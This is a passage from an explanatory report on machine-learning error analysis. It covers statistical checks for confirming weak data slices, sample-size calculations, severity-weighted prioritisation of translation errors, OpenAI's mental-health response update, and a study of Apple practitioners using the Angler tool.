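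### Comparing real gaps with shuffled ones

Repantis and colleagues propose a procedure called JANUS, which estimates the effect of luck by creating fake slices. It works as follows:

1. The team writes a list of yes/no properties before looking at the errors, and splits the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set.
2. For each property, it calculates the lift in the discovery set, which is the error rate among examples with the property minus the error rate among those without it.
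3. It makes decoys by choosing a property at random and shuffling its yes/no labels among the examples. The group sizes stay the same, but the labels no longer have anything to do with the errors, so a decoy's lift is pure chance.
4. For a possible threshold τ, it counts the real properties, *R*, and the decoys, *D*, whose lift is at least τ in either direction. With *L* real properties and *K* decoys, the estimated false discovery proportion is (*L*/*K*) × *D* / *R*.
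5. It uses the smallest threshold at which this estimate is 10% or less, and keeps every property that reaches it.
6. It recalculates the lift of those properties in the holdout set. A property counts as confirmed if the lift has the same sign, is at least 10 points in size, and both groups have enough examples.

Suppose ten properties and 200 decoys are tested against a threshold of 25 points. If eight decoys (4%) reach it, about 0.4 of the ten properties should reach it by luck. If six properties reach it, the estimated share of false positives among them is 0.4/6, or 7%, and all six go on to the holdout set.

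Repantis and colleagues first tried this on a task with a weakness they had built in. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 160 questions that each asked for a project's code from a set of linked tables. Some questions needed one table lookup and others needed three. The model got 58 wrong, sometimes by stopping partway and returning an intermediate entry. JANUS confirmed six of ten properties.

| Property | Error rate with it | Error rate without it | Lift, discovery set | Lift, holdout set |
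| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three lookups | 65% | 7.5% | +67 | +48 |
| Three lookups, question starts from a staff badge | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
| Three lookups, staff badge, confusingly similar rows | 70% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
| Three lookups, confusingly similar rows | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
| Three lookups, tables written as running text | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
| Needed rows near the end of their tables | 22.5% | 50% | −25 | −30 |

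The first five rows show the same weakness, because each requires three lookups. The three largest lifts shrank in the holdout set and the three smallest grew, roughly as expected if luck had affected the order. This is only a hint that luck did, because the properties overlap so much.

The procedure confirmed no weaknesses on either of two public benchmarks. On MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, the model got 44% of 150 questions wrong, and none of seven properties passed the discovery stage. On 115 questions from LongBench v2, which tests reading of long documents, it got 51% wrong, and none of 41 properties passed.

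SliceLine, the attribute search described earlier, still returned groups with high error rates, 55–57% on MuSiQue and 85–93% on LongBench v2. A team that trusted this output would have started work on those groups. But JANUS did not show that the groups were flukes, because SliceLine searched combinations of properties that Repantis and colleagues had not put on their list, and their samples were small.

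### What counts against the decoys

The decoys showed no advantage over standard permutation tests, which shuffle a property's labels in the same way but calculate a separate p-value for each property. Repantis and colleagues combined these tests with Benjamini–Hochberg at *q* = 0.10 and found the same six properties on the table task and none on the benchmarks.

Decoys also led to more false reports. The researchers shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so any pattern a method found was false. The table shows how often each method reported at least one.

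| Data | JANUS, before holdout check | JANUS, after | Benjamini–Hochberg, before | Benjamini–Hochberg, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linked tables | 11.0% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| MuSiQue | 9.9% | 2.6% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 23.0% | 8.5% | 4.6% | 1.4% |

The main problem on LongBench v2 was too few decoys. If no decoy reaches the largest real lift, the estimated false share is zero and that property passes automatically. With 41 properties and 100 decoys, this can easily happen by chance. With 1,000 decoys, false reports after the holdout check fell to 3.7%. A team that can run permutation tests has little reason to use decoys, but the holdout check is still worth keeping because it cut false reports by more than half for both methods.

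The procedure also misses most moderate weaknesses at these sample sizes. Repantis and colleagues simulated data with one real pattern, and JANUS confirmed it in only 1.5–3.7% of simulations when the true gap was 10 points. For JANUS to confirm the pattern in 80% of simulations, the gap had to be about 36–37 points with the sample sizes of the first two tests, and 46–47 points with that of LongBench v2. The empty results on the benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that the model had no weaknesses there.

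More data would only partly solve this problem. The holdout check requires an observed gap of at least 10 points, so a true gap of exactly 10 points fails about half the time, no matter how many examples there are. A team should set the minimum well below the smallest gap it cares about.

### Patterns that language models propose

Testing matters even more when language models write the descriptions, because a model asked for a pattern will nearly always supply one. Pope and colleagues used their method to test 135 descriptions of possible changes for each of three modified models. On average, 108 descriptions passed for a model trained to reason step by step, and 41 passed for a model in which the researchers had edited ten facts. None passed for a model trained to forget Harry Potter, but about 10 of 50 did with a set of prompts about people and other specific subjects.

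*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) measured how often such patterns fail to hold up. In its text tasks, a language model investigated when another model writes longer recipes in French than in English, or answers without hedging. These are habits rather than errors, but the statistical problem is the same. The researchers retested every reported pattern with 100 new queries. They also ran each search with half its queries set aside for a statistical test.

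| How the language model searched | False patterns, no test | False patterns, with test | True patterns per run, no test | True patterns per run, with test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asked the other model about its own behaviour | 93% | 1% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Sent one query per topic from a fixed list | 70% | 2% | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Sent several queries per topic | 63% | 2% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Chose edge cases in light of earlier answers | 45% | 0% | 3.1 | 2.6 |
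| Kept a research log and followed up leads | 27% | 2% | 4.0 | 3.0 |

Testing removed nearly all the false patterns in text. It was less effective on three image tasks, where 7–19% of the remaining patterns were false. For the same number of queries, testing also reduced the number of true patterns found by an average of 36% across all tasks.

The test uses e-values, which suit a team that pays translators in batches. An ordinary p-value loses its meaning if the team keeps adding messages until the result looks significant. An e-value measures evidence on a scale where the average is at most 1 if the slice is not weak, and the team can multiply the e-values from successive batches. One way to calculate it from a batch's p-value is

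*E* = κ × *p*^(κ − 1),

with κ chosen in advance between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, a batch with *p* = 0.01 gives 5. A second such batch raises the total to 25, and an unremarkable third one with *p* = 0.5 lowers it to about 18.

To account for testing multiple slices, the team ranks them by *E* and keeps the top *k*, where *k* is the largest number for which *k* times the *k*th-highest *E* is at least *L*/α. Here *L* is the planned number of slices and α is the tolerated share of false findings. With ten planned slices and α = 0.10, a slice needs an *E* of at least 100 to pass alone, but four slices can pass together if each has an *E* of at least 25.

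Madras and colleagues also developed a method called DISCO, which doesn't require the team to fix the number of slices beforehand. It found 7.1 true patterns per run in the text tasks, with almost no false ones. A simpler rule, which accepts a pattern as soon as its own *E* passes a fixed level, found 7.9 true patterns per run, and about 1% of its findings were false. But this rule doesn't guarantee a limit on the share of false findings, and that share exceeded the target in simulations where real patterns were sparse.

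### How many examples a test needs

The number of examples depends mainly on the size of the gap. To distinguish an error rate *p*₁ inside a slice from *p*₂ outside it, with equal numbers of examples in each group, a team needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

in each group. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a gap that really exists, at 80%. For 30% against 20%, this is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 290 examples per group.

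| Error rate in the slice | Error rate outside | Examples needed in each group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 20% | about 1,090 |
| 30% | 20% | about 290 |
| 40% | 20% | about 80 |
| 40% | 5% | about 20 |

The last row is the fever example. The approximation is rough for such small groups, so the team should collect somewhat more than 20.

Messages outside the slice are usually easy to find, and scoring more of them reduces the number needed inside it. With 2,000 scored messages outside, telling 30% from 20% takes about 176 inside instead of 290. If the slice makes up 1% of traffic, finding 176 means searching about 17,600 logged messages. A language model can sort these, so that translators need to score only the ones that fit the slice.

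Testing more slices requires more examples per group. If a team tests 20 slices and divides the 5% significance level equally among them, a simple and strict correction, it needs about 550 examples per group. If it first uses other data to narrow the list to three, it needs about 390. This is a good reason to use cheap grader scores for the search and reserve the translators for the shortlisted slices.

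Small samples also exaggerate the differences they detect. With 50 examples in each group, a test has only about a 21% chance of detecting a true difference between rates of 30% and 20%. The observed gap must be at least 17 points to be significant, so any significant result in the right direction overestimates the true 10-point gap by at least 70%.

### When the slice is too small

The best solution is to collect more examples by searching a longer period of the logs or asking translators to supply realistic messages. A language model can also write new versions of the messages the team already has, but five versions of one sentence provide less evidence than five separate sentences. If results within each group of *m* versions have correlation ρ, the effective sample size is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. So 60 messages with five versions each, and a correlation of 0.5, count as about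 100 examples instead of 300.

If there are no more examples, the team can test a broader slice, such as "figurative language about the body" instead of "figurative language about fever". This only works if the model is also weak on the added messages, so the team should check that its error rate on them is similar to its error rate on the original slice.

A team with a small slice can also settle for detecting only large gaps in error rate. With 50 messages in the slice, many outside it and an error rate of 20% there, a test has 80% power to detect a gap of about 19 percentage points. A non-significant result should be reported with a confidence interval. If the model gets 6 of 15 messages wrong, the 95% interval for the true error rate is roughly 20% to 64%, so the slice may be no worse than average or much worse.

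When the team has to put a single number on a small slice, it can pull the observed rate towards the average:

estimate = average + (observed rate − average) × *V* / (*V* + *s*²)

Here *V* is the variance of true error rates across slices, and *s* is the standard error of the slice's observed rate. In the earlier example of slices with 50 messages, *s* is about 4.2 points. If true rates had a standard deviation of 4 points around an average of 10%, a slice with an observed rate of 22% would get an estimate of about 16%. The team can estimate *V* by subtracting the variance due to sampling from the variance of the observed rates.

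None of this casts doubt on the individual failures. If a translator confirms that the model mistranslated a message about a drug dose, the team knows that the model can make that mistake, but not how often it does so on similar messages.

### A checking procedure

1. Ask two or three people to describe the slice separately, then turn each distinct description into a rule that a stranger could apply. For "people feeding a giraffe", Johnson and colleagues required a person in the picture and food in someone's hand or the giraffe's mouth.
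2. Choose the smallest gap worth acting on and calculate the number of examples needed to detect it.
3. Take messages from a part of the log that played no role in finding the slice. Keep near-duplicates and messages from the same account together, so that none of them appear on both sides of the split.
4. Mark which messages fit the rule without looking at the model's output. For comparison, draw messages that don't fit from the same language pair and period, including some that fit a rival description.
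5. Mix the groups and have translators score them without knowing which message belongs to which.
6. Calculate a p-value for each slice and apply Benjamini–Hochberg to all the slices tested in this round.
7. Record the gap measured on these new messages, with its interval, and discard the one from the original search. If the slice fails and someone rewrites the description, test the new version on messages that nobody has scored yet.

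## Ranking slices by error rate, frequency and stakes

A team that has confirmed several weak slices usually can't repair them all at once. One way to rank them is to multiply three numbers:

priority = requests in the slice × error rate × severity weight

The severity weight is how much an error of a given kind counts relative to errors of other kinds. An error with a weight of 5 counts as much as five errors with a weight of 1.

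The table applies this formula to four invented slices. The translation model in the example receives 100,000 requests and gets 5% of them wrong overall.

| Slice | Requests | Error rate | Errors | Weight | Priority | Priority, counting only errors above the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Informal chat | 20,000 | 6% | 1,200 | 1 | 1,200 | 200 |
| Numbers and currency | 3,000 | 12% | 360 | 5 | 1,800 | 1,050 |
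| Medical symptoms | 400 | 25% | 100 | 25 | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| Game jargon | 1,000 | 40% | 400 | 1 | 400 | 350 |

Game jargon has the highest error rate, informal chat produces the most errors, and medical symptoms rank first once the weights are applied. A random sample of the logs favours frequent errors, so in 1,000 requests the team would expect to find 12 errors in chat, about four each in jargon and numbers, and one in medical messages.

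The last column uses a variant of the formula:

priority = requests × (error rate in the slice − average error rate) × severity weight

The reason for using this variant is that a repair is more likely to bring a slice up to the model's usual standard than to remove every error. Chat drops from third place to last because its error rate is barely above average. But the variant gives a score of zero to any slice with an average error rate, however dangerous the errors are. If the model mistranslated 5% of messages about drug doses, the team would still want to know. The full count is a better measure of harm, and the variant roughly estimates how much of it a repair could remove.

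### How firm the ranking is

The 25% error rate for medical symptoms might come from 10 errors in 40 scored messages. The 95% interval for the true rate would then run from about 14% to 40%, and the priority score from about 1,400 to 4,000. Numbers and currency, with a score of 1,800, could easily be the higher priority. If the team found those 40 messages by drawing 10,000 requests at random, the size of the slice is also uncertain, and the score's range widens to about 1,200 to 4,600.

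The two slices tie when the medical error rate is 18%. The team would need to score about 250 medical messages to have an 80% chance of showing that the true rate is higher than that. This could be a poor use of translators' time if people disagree about the medical weight. With a weight of 10 instead of 25, numbers rank first and medical symptoms fall to third, behind chat. Medical symptoms rank first with any weight above 18 and stay ahead of chat with any weight above 12, so the team only needs to agree on whether the weight is below 12, between 12 and 18, or above 18.

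Giving every medical error a weight of 25 is also too simple. If 10 of the 100 medical errors are critical (weight 25), 30 are major (5) and 60 are minor (1), the slice scores 250 + 150 + 60 = 460 and drops to third place. Weighting each confirmed error separately is more accurate on average, but it makes the score depend on a few rare errors. A sample of 40 medical messages would contain no critical errors about 36% of the time.

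The mix of severities can change when the team replaces the model. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models on 10,000 questions and scored each answer for severity from 0 to 4. It then estimated how quickly each model's errors became rarer as severity increased. Differences in error rate left about 65% of the variation in this measure unexplained. Two models can therefore be wrong equally often while one makes serious errors much more often, so a team should not reuse the average severity it measured on an older model.

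### Where severity weights come from

Translators have a widely used severity scale in MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a scheme for marking errors in translations. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, describe its four default levels:

- Neutral (multiplier 0) covers matters of preference and errors that aren't the translator's fault.
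- Minor (1) means a limited effect on how usable, understandable or reliable the text is.
- Major (5) means a serious effect on those things, for example through a significant change of meaning.
- Critical (25) means that the whole text is unfit for its purpose, or that the error risks serious physical, financial or reputational harm.

Each error adds penalty points, which are measured relative to the text's length. In one example from Lommel and colleagues, a client tolerates 10 points per 1,000 words, which allows ten minor errors or two major ones, but a single critical error would fail the text.

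These multipliers don't measure harm to users. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, fixed the weight of a minor error at 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major one. They chose 5, which best balanced keeping the ranking of translation systems stable with telling the systems apart. They dropped the critical level because they expected raters to disagree about where it begins. They gave minor punctuation errors a weight of only 0.1, partly because a program can easily correct them.

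Other schemes use different ratios. The Directorate-General for Translation's *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024), the European Parliament's marking guide for work by its contractors, uses multipliers of 50, 150 and 1,500, a ratio of 1:3:30. The highest multiplier is probably 1,500 so that one critical error reduces the mark for the shortest sample, 1,500 characters, from 100 to zero. *LQM* (2026), a recent scheme for machine translation, keeps 1, 5 and 25. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) compared four sets of weights and found that 1, 5 and 10 gave the most stable rankings.

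The choice of weights matters a great deal in the worked example. In the table below, chat errors count as minor, errors in numbers as major and medical errors as critical. The table applies the European Parliament's weights and the four sets from that comparison.

| Weights (minor, major, critical) | Informal chat | Numbers and currency | Medical symptoms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 3, 30 | 1,200 | 1,080 | **3,000** |
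| 1, 5, 25 | 1,200 | 1,800 | **2,500** |
| 1, 5, 15 | 1,200 | **1,800** | 1,500 |
| 1, 5, 10 | 1,200 | **1,800** | 1,000 |
| 1, 3, 9 | **1,200** | 1,080 | 900 |

Each of the three slices ranks first under at least one set of weights. A team that borrows a published scale adopts priorities that someone else chose, usually for an unrelated purpose. It would do better to ask the people responsible for the product, for example, how many clumsy chat translations they would leave unfixed to prevent one wrong medical instruction.

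Specialists can describe the consequences of an error. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025), translators scored translations of instructions that a children's hospital in Seattle had given to patients going home. The scores ran from 1 (harms the patient) through 2 (impairs care) and 3 (delays care) to 5 (no effect). One translation that scored 1 called a nasogastric tube, which carries food to the stomach, a "test tube". Another, which scored 2, turned a warning about "changes in sensation" after surgery into one about "changes in poetry". When translators weren't sure of an error's clinical effect, two paediatricians decided.

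The table shows the share of 148 sections that contained an error with a score of 1 to 3.

| Language | Machine translation | Professional translation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

The system was a Microsoft translation model, and newer models may do better. But "medical messages" is too broad a slice to rank when the rate of harmful errors varies this much between languages.

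Doctors don't always agree on which errors are severe. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked three physicians to rate each possible recommendation in 100 medical cases. The researchers counted an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe, and otherwise moved it down a level. This keeps one alarmist rater from skewing a comparison of models, but it also downgrades some errors that really are severe. If each physician independently recognised a severe error 80% of the time, all three would do so only 51% of the time.

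Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical adviser who always recommended doing nothing. That advice carried a risk of severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the AI systems. The stakes of a slice likewise depend on what users would do without the model. A bad translation of a symptom does more harm to someone who could have called an interpreter than to someone who had no other way to communicate. More than 80% of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' study were omissions, and omissions are easy to overlook in a translation that otherwise reads well.

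Language models could rate severity much more cheaply than people, but their ratings may not match people's. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), people's ratings of colour and age errors differed by about 20 points on average, while GPT-4o's differed by about 2. Current models may be closer to people, but a team should still compare a sample of the model's ratings with its own.

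### The trouble with multiplying ratings

Engineers have used a similar formula for decades in failure mode and effects analysis. A team lists the ways a product or process could fail, then rates each from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and how hard it would be to detect. The team multiplies the three ratings to get the risk priority number.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, tested the method in two English hospitals and set out the mathematical objection to multiplying its ratings. The ratings are ordinal, so 8 is worse than 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, and their product has no clear meaning. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as products, and some of them arise in 24 different ways. The same small change in a rating can also have very different effects. Ratings of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, as do 8, 3 and 8, but raising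 severity, the first rating, by one point takes the first product to 256 and the second to only 216.

An example in Quality Digest, a trade magazine, has two faults that both score 240. One can kill the customer, but inspectors will catch nearly all the defective parts (10 × 8 × 3). The other causes a minor annoyance and usually escapes inspection (3 × 8 × 10). Car makers already required action on any fault with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its score. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), from the German car industry's quality centre, says that a joint German and American handbook has now replaced the risk priority number with an "action priority". According to Quality Digest, this is a matrix that gives most weight to severity, then probability, then detection.

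The objection applies only partly to slices. The number of requests and the error rate are real quantities, and multiplying them gives the number of errors. Multiplying that by a severity weight is also legitimate if the team believes that one critical error is as bad as, say, 25 minor ones. The calculation stops making sense if the team uses a severity rating from 1 to 5 directly as the weight.

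Shebl and colleagues also found that neither hospital team, when studying how staff gave two antibiotics, listed missed doses as a possible failure. Missed doses were the most common kind of incident in the hospitals' records, accounting for seven of the 22 relevant incidents. The teams' probability estimates also bore little relation to how often staff had reported each failure. A translation team with usage logs can count requests instead of guessing, but it can still rank only the slices it has found.

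### Minimum standards and mandatory review

Instead of multiplying, a team can set a limit, such as a maximum error rate of 30% for any group of users, and fix whatever exceeds it before anything else. In the worked example, that puts game jargon first. One practitioner told Robertson and colleagues that the aim was to help "the tail end of users that have poor experience".

The main argument for a floor is that any score based on the number of requests ranks small groups last. Somali speakers may send few requests partly because the translations are so poor, in which case low traffic is a bad reason to ignore the problem.

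A floor can make the model worse on other slices, though. *Slice Tuner* (Tae and Whang, 2020) decides how much new training data to collect for each slice, with a setting for how much weight to put on equal performance. On photographs of clothing, raising that weight from zero to the heaviest setting reduced the largest gap between a slice and the overall average from 0.402 to 0.217, but increased the average loss from 0.284 to 0.317. On census data, the same change barely affected either number, so the harm from a floor seems to vary a lot from case to case.

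The result also depends on how finely the team divides its users. Among hundreds of tiny groups, some will breach the floor by chance. Some slices, such as garbled speech transcripts, may never meet it however much the team spends. A team can reduce these problems by applying the floor only to slices above a minimum size, and only when the whole confidence interval for the error rate lies above the limit.

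Under mandatory review, whenever someone confirms an error above a set severity, a named person must investigate it and record what the team will do, however rare the error is. The team doesn't have to decide how many minor errors equal a critical one. Lommel and colleagues note that many translation quality systems similarly fail any text with one critical error. Martos and colleagues explain that US law also requires human review of machine translations of medical documents "when accuracy is essential".

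The difficulty is deciding what counts as severe. If the team labels a third of its slices critical, the rule no longer helps it choose. Applying the rule to topics instead of individual errors would also miss many critical errors. If 1% of the 1,200 errors in informal chat were critical, chat would contain 12 critical errors, two more than the medical slice in the mixed-severity example above. A topic label could put a message like "The fever burns you out" in either slice.

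### Benefit for the cost

The priority score measures how bad a problem is, but a team also needs to know how much a repair would help and how much effort it would take. The next table adds invented figures for both to the worked example.

| Slice | Priority | Share a repair would remove | Reduction in score | Cost in working days | Reduction per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers and currency | 1,800 | 80% | 1,440 | 10 | 144 |
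| Game jargon | 400 | 75% | 300 | 5 | 60 |
| Medical symptoms | 2,500 | 50% | 1,250 | 50 | 25 |
| Informal chat | 1,200 | 10% | 120 | 60 | 2 |

A team with 50 days that followed the priority score would work only on medical symptoms and reduce the total by 1,250. Repairing the numbers and jargon slices would reduce it by 1,740 in 15 days.

*Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets* (Cox, 2012) compared ranking rules of this kind in simulations. Ranking by formulas such as probability times impact sometimes achieved only 60% of the risk reduction possible with the same budget. Ranking by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98–100%, except when the budget covered very few risks.

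The worked example shows why small budgets are an exception. With 60 days, a team that starts at the top of the list that accounts for repair time repairs the numbers and jargon slices, then has 45 days left, too few to repair medical symptoms. If it skipped jargon, it could repair numbers and medical symptoms, for a reduction of 2,690. Four slices have only 16 combinations, so the team can compare them all.

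Cox's simulations assumed that the risks didn't affect one another, which is rarely true of slices. "Take 5 ml twice a day" belongs to both the medical slice and the numbers slice, so a mistranslated dose counts twice in the table, and repairing one slice lowers the other's score. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, points out that working down a priority list is inconsistent with maximizing the benefit when the benefits of different actions are uncertain and correlated. A team should at least count each error once and recalculate the scores after every repair.

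The hardest number to estimate is the share of errors that a repair would remove. For repairs that consist of adding training data, Tae and Whang estimate it by training the model on samples of different sizes and fitting a curve:

loss = *b* × *x*^(−*a*)

*x* is the number of training examples in the slice, and *b* and *a* are constants that the program fits to the results. Doubling the data reduces the loss by 19% if *a* is 0.3, but by only 3% if *a* is 0.05. It can therefore make sense to give very different budgets to two slices with the same error rate.

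In one test with ten slices of 200 clothing photographs each, the method divided 6,000 new photographs very unevenly, adding 1,701 to one slice and none to another. On another image dataset, simpler rules, such as adding the same amount to every slice, needed 15–100% more data to reach the same loss. These tests used small image and census models. Retraining a large translation model many times to fit such curves would take a lot of compute, so teams will often have to rely on how well similar repairs worked in the past.

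Ranking by the effort a fix takes also favours easy fixes, so a team can postpone a difficult medical slice every quarter. This is a good reason to combine the rules. A team could require review of confirmed critical errors, reserve part of its budget for slices below the floor, and spend the rest where it gets the largest reduction per day of work.

### OpenAI and mental health conversations

OpenAI worked on ChatGPT's conversations with people in distress because the stakes were high, even though these slices were rare. On 3 October 2025, it updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, with help from more than 170 clinicians. Later that month, it published estimates of how common these conversations were and how much the replies had improved.

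| Category | Users in a given week | Messages | Acceptable replies on hard cases, August model | Acceptable replies on hard cases, October model | Estimated fall in undesired replies in real traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% | 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% | 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 97% | about 80% |

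The categories overlap, since one message can show signs of more than one problem. For suicide, the user figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI warned that all its frequency estimates could change materially as its methods improved, because detecting anything this rare produces many false alarms.

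The priority formula would have put psychosis and mania near the bottom of the list because they account for about 10 in every 100,000 messages. Even if the model had failed on all ten, a weight of 25 would give a score of 250, less than the score for game jargon in the worked example. They would rank above numbers and currency only if each failure had a weight above 180. That weight may be reasonable for a reply that encourages a delusion, but no standard translation scale has weights close to it.

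OpenAI's stated reasons were closer to a severity threshold. It began with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common among mental health emergencies and their symptoms tend to be intense and serious. Depression is more common, but OpenAI's work on suicide and self-harm already covered its most acute form. The clinicians it consulted agreed with these choices.

To measure progress, OpenAI built sets of conversations chosen because they were likely to produce bad replies, with more than 1,000 each for mental health and for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) adds that the tests centred on cases where its existing models weren't yet responding well, and that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

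On the mental health set, acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92%, so undesired replies fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%. OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction in real traffic. Part of the difference probably comes from how the set was selected. A model scores low by design on a set built from its own failures, and another model that was no better overall would score higher if it failed on different conversations. For suicide and self-harm, however, undesired replies fell slightly less on the hard set (61%) than in traffic (65%).

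The traffic estimate is closer to what users experienced, but it gives only a relative change. A 65% fall could mean a drop from 20% of these replies to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so outsiders can't tell how much harm remained or whether the slice should still have been a priority. OpenAI had also begun routing sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, which may have changed the mix of conversations in the comparison.

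Clinicians also reviewed more than 1,800 replies. They found that the new model gave 39% fewer undesired replies on mental health, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. These reductions are relative to GPT-4o, an older model, so they aren't directly comparable with the figures in the table.

If half the replies were undesirable, the clinicians' agreement rate of 71–77% would give a kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54, which is moderate. If only a fifth were, kappa would be 0.09 to 0.28. The clinicians disagreed about roughly one reply in four, while the automatic grader failed only 8% of the new model's replies on the mental health set. Many clinicians would probably accept some of the replies it failed and reject some that it passed. Before ranking this slice against others again, OpenAI would need clinicians to settle what a good reply looks like in the cases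 they dispute.

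## What practitioners need in order to choose

The ranking formulas need a request count, an error rate and a severity weight for every slice. Translation teams seldom have all three, because they have to pay translators to find the errors and must choose which slices to pay for before they know what the translators will find. To study how people at Apple make such decisions, Robertson and colleagues interviewed 13 practitioners who worked on several kinds of model, then watched seven people who work on Apple's translation models explore challenge sets in Angler.

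### How practitioners find and judge problems

Seven of the 13 interviewees worked on models that process images. The others worked on language, forecasting, recommendations, gesture recognition or tools for other developers. The researchers looked beyond the translation team because that team mostly reacted to bug reports and to published findings about bias, or took random samples of requests.

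Six interviewees learned about problems from users or from testing with users. One showed an app to a few people and discovered that the model put every picture containing a hand into the same class, often wrongly. This had not shown up on the usual test set because that set came from the same source as the training data, where hands and that class happened to occur together.

Users of translation systems probably complain more about awkward wording than about wrong meaning. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation*, by Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, cites evidence that awkward wording reduces users' trust in a system more than wrong meaning does, although wrong meaning can mislead them more.

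Five interviewees brainstormed possible failures with people who knew the users or the subject. A researcher in gesture recognition already knew which inputs were hard for the model, and asked designers and accessibility experts which of those mattered in realistic use. Brainstorming identifies types of failure, but someone still has to find examples of them. The results also go out of date. One manager gave the example of offensive language, where new slang keeps appearing.

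The remaining route is to compare requests with the training data, as Angler does. This can reveal problems that nobody has reported or imagined.

However they found a failure, interviewees then collected similar examples to see whether it was a one-off. They judged its scope by how many users it affected and how often it happened, and its severity by what it did to the user's experience. One team asked its annotators to flag any prediction they found offensive or egregious. A problem can rank high on one of these criteria and low on another, and one data scientist said that prioritising was "not just a pure data science question".

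### What Angler displays

Angler opens with a table with one row per challenge set. The columns give the number of training sentences and logged sentences, the average ChrF and familiarity scores, and the train ratio. Small charts show how the scores are spread within each set. Users can sort by any one column.

Clicking a row brings up 100 random sentences from the set and its most distinctive keywords. The keywords also serve as the topic names. Some names are informative, such as "health, nursing, care, medical", and others are not, such as "haha, lol, so, you".

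A second screen shows one set in detail. A timeline gives the number of requests over time, and the user can switch between six other views:

- the keywords
- a map of the sentences, with outlines showing where the training data and the logs are concentrated
- the spread of ChrF scores
- the spread of familiarity scores
- the apps that the requests came from, where known
- the overlap with other challenge sets

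In Angler, selecting part of one chart filters everything else on the screen. For example, a user can select the least familiar messages in a health topic, see when people sent them, read the sentences, delete any that don't belong and export the rest for translators. Angler runs in a web browser and requires no programming, so designers and product managers can use it too.

### How seven people chose among the sets

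Three participants were engineers, and four worked in product management, design or analytics. They explored training data and usage logs from their own English–Spanish model. All knew a little Spanish, but not enough to check most of the translations.

Each session lasted 45 to 60 minutes, including a tutorial. Participants first explored a set of messages whose numbers differed between the input and the translation, then a topic of their own choice. Finally, the researchers gave them an imaginary budget of 2,000 sentences for expert translators to rate, correct or both, and asked how they would divide it. Participants said the task was realistic.

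All seven treated low ChrF, low familiarity and a low train ratio as signs of risk, but none relied on the metrics alone. Five began by sorting the table on one or more of these measures, and four of those five also preferred larger sets.

Reading the sentences changed participants' view of some sets. One participant found a lot of spam, pornography and automated messages. An engineer recalled earlier data that seemed from its keywords to be articles but turned out to contain fraudulent messages. Testing a model on that data would have shown little about how well the model translates articles.

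Three participants prioritized topics that seemed to represent a coherent use, but they disagreed about explicit sexual content. One wanted to spend the money on uses that matched the company's values, such as helping small business owners. Another argued that if people were translating explicit content, the team had no reason to treat it differently. More data would not settle the disagreement, because it was about how much the errors mattered. In the priority formula, the first participant would give explicit content a low weight, and the second would weight it like any other topic. A low weight for the whole topic would also lower the priority of errors that affect people who use explicit words to describe symptoms to a doctor or report an assault.

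Participants also considered what was at stake in a conversation and whether an error would mislead someone, as a wrong date might. Three looked for number errors that they could spot without knowing Spanish, such as $1,100 becoming $100. Robertson and colleagues suggest that an obvious error may not mislead users but could reduce their trust in the product. However, the change to $100 is obvious only to someone who sees both versions, and a landlord who receives only the Spanish message would see a believable figure.

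Two participants wanted to save the translators for complex errors and have the team fix the rest, such as wrong numbers, more cheaply. An engineer thought specialist vocabulary might be worth paying for. Participants often wanted to fund only a particular group of messages within a set.

### Why most of them gave no numbers

Most participants would not say how many of the 2,000 sentences each set should get. Robertson and colleagues attribute this partly to the long list and short session. Angler's method keeps 100 topics, so even an hour would have allowed only 36 seconds for each. Participants also often wanted more information or different sets.

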